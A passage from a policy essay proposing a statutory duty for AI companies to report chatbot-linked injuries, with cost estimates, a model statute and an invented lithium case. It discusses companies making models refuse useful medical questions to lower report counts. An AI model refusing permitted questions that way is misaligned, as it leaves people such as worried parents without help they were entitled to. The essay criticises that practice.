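Usage figures also help address the common worry that companies will make their models refuse useful questions to keep the number of reports down. The worry is reasonable, since Chen and colleagues suggested that fear of liability may already make chatbots cautious about medicines. Refusals can also hurt people. For example, a woman who can't get an answer about her child's fever at 2 a.m. may wait until morning when she should not.

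Suppose a model answers a million questions about medicines in a quarter and 100 users report harm. The company then makes it refuse 80% of such questions, and reports drop to 20. The count looks five times better, but the rate is still one per 10,000 answers:

100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 20 ÷ 200,000 = 1 in 10,000

A regulator with both figures would see that the answers were no safer. Companies should also report how often the model declines to answer, and treat harm from a refusal as an incident. These measures would not remove the incentive completely, because journalists may still print the raw count.

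### Keeping conversations without reading everyone's

Without the conversation, an investigator has to guess what the AI said, as the doctors in the bromide case had to guess what ChatGPT had told their patient. Keeping every conversation forever would solve this but would be a serious intrusion. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring training runs.

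By contrast, a New Jersey bill would generally prohibit companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). This limit is compatible with incident reporting if the law makes an exception for conversations under complaint. When a company hears of an injury, it would preserve the relevant conversation and continue deleting the rest.

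The regulator should receive the text of the conversation only if the user agrees or, if the user has died, the next of kin agrees. Otherwise, the company would send the build number, the subject and the alleged injury, and keep the text in case a court asks for it. This will make some reports weaker. Removing names is not a good substitute for consent, because a long conversation about an illness, a marriage and a job can identify somebody without a name.

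### Deaths, and a regulator that has to answer

The pesticide rule does not require a company to ask for missing facts, even after a death. An AI company should have to ask whoever reported the death for them at least once, as Elanco now must when a pet wearing its collar dies. The reports should also include suicides.

Part 159 also does not require EPA to do anything with a report. A duty to answer individuals achieves little by itself, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows. The bureau forwards each complaint about a bank or lender to the company, which must respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from looking at the complaints together. The system for reporting vaccine reactions works better because officials monitor it for unusual patterns.

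The FDA publishes potential signals of serious risks from its drug reports every quarter. An AI regulator could do the same, and state within a fixed time how it will respond to each one. It may sometimes need to force a company to withdraw a version. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), which proposes recalls for companion chatbots, observes that most recalls are voluntary in practice, and that having a mandatory power matters even if agencies seldom use it.

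AI companies are likely to object on free speech grounds. Character.AI argued in Megan Garcia's case that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage, and the parties later settled. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation.

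A requirement to report injuries is easier to defend in court than a power to order changes to a chatbot's answers, because reporting requires a company to pass on a customer's claim that she was hospitalized, not to take a position on a controversial subject. A court might well allow an order to warn about a dangerous drug combination but strike down one about how a chatbot should discuss abortion. A regulator could reduce the legal risk by starting with published findings and warnings, and by limiting compulsory changes to advice that leads to physical injury.

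### How many reports a billion users would send

Gailmard and colleagues fear that reports could flood an agency, and the FDA's experience supports this. Reports to the FDA of harm from drugs rose from under 300,000 in 2004 to just over 1.2 million in 2014, mostly because companies reported more, according to Citeline's *Adverse Event Reports Rising, FDA Staffing Levels Not Keeping Pace*. The FDA now receives over two million a year, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

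OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Nobody knows how many of them would allege harm, so the table shows several rates. It uses EPA's pesticide estimates of $174 per incident for the company and 13 minutes for the agency. The last column assumes a reviewer instead spends four hours on each case, reading the conversation and the medical records. A full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year.

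| Users who allege harm in a year | Reports | Cost to the company | Agency staff at 13 minutes each | Agency staff at four hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | $17,400 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | $174,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | $1.74 million | 1 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | $17.4 million | 11 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | $174 million | 108 | 2,000 |

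Pesticide reporting rates suggest that the lower rows are realistic. American companies have reported about one incident a year for every 3,000 people in the country, including incidents with pets and plants. At that rate, a billion users would produce about 330,000 reports a year.

An American law would presumably cover only Americans. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites a survey that suggests about 85 million of them had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. If one in 10,000 of these users alleged harm each year, there would be 8,500 annual reports about health advice.

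An agency with 20 reviewers could read every case if it received up to about 10,000 reports a year. At 100,000, it could read them all only if it was much larger than most AI regulators are likely to be, but it would not need to if companies described 6% of incidents individually, as pesticide companies do. Twelve people could fully review those 6,000 cases, and companies could submit the other 94,000 as data. At a million reports, reviewing even 6% would take 120 people, so the agency would have to read every case involving death or a threat to life and only a random sample of the moderate ones.

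Samples are good at measuring common problems. If 20% of 100,000 reports concern medicines, a random sample of 1,000 will usually put the share between 17.5% and 22.5%. They are poor at finding rare ones. If 20 of the 100,000 reports describe the same dangerous error about a heart drug, the sample has about an 82% chance of containing none of them:

(1 − 1,000/100,000)^20 ≈ 0.82

For this reason, AI companies should report each mild case as one line in a data file, rather than sending only totals as in EPA's aggregate reports. Each line should give the build number, subject, symptom, severity, and the user's age and sex if known. A computer can search all 100,000 lines for the heart drug. Age and sex are worth recording. Dai and colleagues recall that doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination as a general problem, and only later analysis of the reports showed that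 it seemed limited to younger men.

To keep a large volume of reports manageable, the rule should require less detail about mild cases rather than reduce the range of incidents that must be reported. A company that keeps complaints in a database can export one line per complaint at almost no cost, probably far less than $174.

### A short model duty

A statute based on these choices could be fairly short:

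1. The duty applies to any company that develops a general-purpose AI model or offers one to the public. A deployer that hears of an incident must forward it to the developer within five days.
2. A company must report if it knows, or has heard, that a person used its product and that the person, or somebody in that person's care, then died, fell ill, suffered an injury or lost more than $5,000. The complaint must link the harm to the product's advice or refusal, or to a long conversation with it. Nobody has to prove the link.
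3. A company knows what its employees, contractors and agents learn in dealing with users or safety, and what its automated systems flag. It must offer a visible way to complain and run a filter for reports of injury.
4. It has 15 days to report a death and 30 days to report a life-threatening illness or a hospital admission. It submits all other incidents every quarter, one line each.
5. It must freeze the conversation when it learns of an incident, and keep it for five years together with a working copy of the model. The regulator sees the text only with consent or a court order.
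6. After a death or hospital admission, it must ask once for missing facts, and report new ones within 15 days.
7. It must submit any internal test that shows dangerous advice on a new subject, to a new group or more often than earlier submissions showed.
8. It must report usage and refusals by subject and build number every quarter.
9. The regulator must publish possible signals every quarter and announce within 90 days what it will do about each.
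10. A report is not an admission of fault.

The first item would cover a two-person startup, which might need a simpler form. The fifth would burden developers that release a new version every week, though they could store only what changed.

### One complaint under the duty

In an invented case, Ruth is 61 and takes lithium for bipolar disorder. On April 2 she mentions this to a pharmacy chain's chatbot, which runs on another company's model and remembers earlier conversations. On April 20 she asks what to take for a sore knee. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen and does not mention lithium, although ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a poisonous level. On May 1 she goes into the hospital with tremors, vomiting and confusion. She stays four nights and recovers.

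On May 6 Ruth's sister emails the pharmacy's support address, and the pharmacy counts as informed once a contractor there reads the message. It freezes the conversation, forwards the complaint to the developer by May 11 and reports to the regulator by June 5. A manager suspects that a stomach bug dehydrated Ruth, and dehydration can also raise lithium levels. The pharmacy can include that opinion in its report, but it still has to file one.

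Ruth agrees to share the conversation. The build number identifies a model version released on March 15. The developer replays her question 200 times with the April 2 conversation in memory, and the answer leaves out the lithium warning 124 times. When the developer puts the lithium in the same message as the question, the warning is missing only three times. The model can identify the interaction but often misses it when the user mentioned the lithium weeks earlier.

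The regulator's reviewer has a blood test, the chatbot's exact words, and a receipt for ibuprofen dated April 21. Ruth says she had never bought it before. The reviewer rates the case as only probable, because she might have bought ibuprofen without asking anybody.

One probable case would not justify much. But the quarterly data contain 12 similar complaints in 60,000 conversations about painkillers with lithium users since March 15, and three in 90,000 in the period before:

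- 12 ÷ 60,000 = 2 per 10,000
- 3 ÷ 90,000 = 0.33 per 10,000

The rate is six times as high with the new version. If the two versions were equally dangerous, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries. The regulator also checks for a news story that might have prompted complaints and finds none.

The regulator publishes the signal in July. The developer changes the system so that it looks up a user's known medicines before suggesting a drug. In August the regulator runs its own replays and finds the warning missing in 1% of them. It also finds that the chatbot now declines 11% of all painkiller questions, up from 3%, and asks the developer to reduce this. In September it closes the case, publishes its findings and tells pharmacies that used the March version to alert customers on lithium.

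That takes less than five months from the email, compared with about eight years for Seresto. Real cases would often go worse than Ruth's. If she had never told her sister about the chatbot, the regulator would have had 11 complaints instead of 12, and if the other patients had also blamed a stomach bug, it would have had none.

### Looking for harm without waiting for complaints

Active surveillance could find the people who never complain. Because no surveillance data existed, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 accounts from people who believed chatbots had harmed their own or someone else's mental health. The accounts were self-selected, so researchers cannot tell from them how common the problem is or whether the chatbots caused it.

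One approach is to search the conversations that companies already hold. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks companies to share anonymized data on harm with health authorities and independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported an injury. These cases could show what usually comes before a crisis. But the paper describes the automated tools that sort such conversations as imperfect, and even a perfect tool could analyze only what users type.

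A panel of volunteers would report outcomes. Dai and colleagues describe a similar project that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, ran on YouTube in 2020 and 2021. Volunteers installed a browser extension and reported videos they regretted watching, and the study found that YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos. For AI advice, volunteers could share their conversations, answer a monthly question about their health and let researchers see their medical records.

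The size of the panel limits what it can find. If advice makes one user in 100 mildly ill each year, a panel of 100,000 would include about 1,000 of them, enough to detect the problem. If it seriously injures one in a million, the panel would probably include none, while a service with a billion users would injure 1,000 people. Reports are better for rare, severe harm, and panels for common, mild harm that nobody bothers to report. A panel can also show what share of injured users complain, which would let the regulator estimate the true total from the reports.

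Panel volunteers are probably healthier and more careful than other users, and few people would join during a psychotic episode. Even so, a panel is the best available way to measure underreporting, and a regulator should pay for one from the first year.

### Leaving it to the courts

Another approach is liability law. The New Jersey bill would classify chatbots as consumer products, and a provider could be liable for an injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill, which was still in committee as of mid-November 2026, is based on a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups. EPIC (2026) compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire.

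The comparison is weaker for advice than for chargers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, partly because the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot differs from a book because it answers one person's question about her own medicines, and a statute could change the rule. Without such a statute, an injured user may lose a lawsuit even if the advice was plainly wrong.

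Liability has two advantages over reporting. It compensates the victim, and the prospect of money encourages people to come forward, as it did with Imprelis. But it leaves large gaps. Ruth recovered after four nights, and few lawyers would take her case against a company that could blame a stomach bug. The defendant may also run out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group expects the company's technology to remain in use under license, with Disney opening the bidding at $20 million. It wants Congress to impose a duty of care toward children, with prevention first and the courts as a backstop.

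A reporting duty would supply evidence to people who sue companies, and companies will object to it for that reason. Stricter liability would make them more reluctant to report, because any report could lead to a claim. A fine on the pesticide scale would not worry a company that faces a $2 million lawsuit. A legislature that adopts strict liability therefore needs much larger penalties for failing to report, and could reduce them for companies that report late but voluntarily. Shielding the reports from courts would be a worse solution, as the PFOA case suggests.

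The bankruptcy also exposes a weakness in the pesticide rule. The duty on former registrants works only if the company still exists and can be reached. An AI rule should transfer the old complaints, the preserved conversations and the duty to report to whoever takes over the model.
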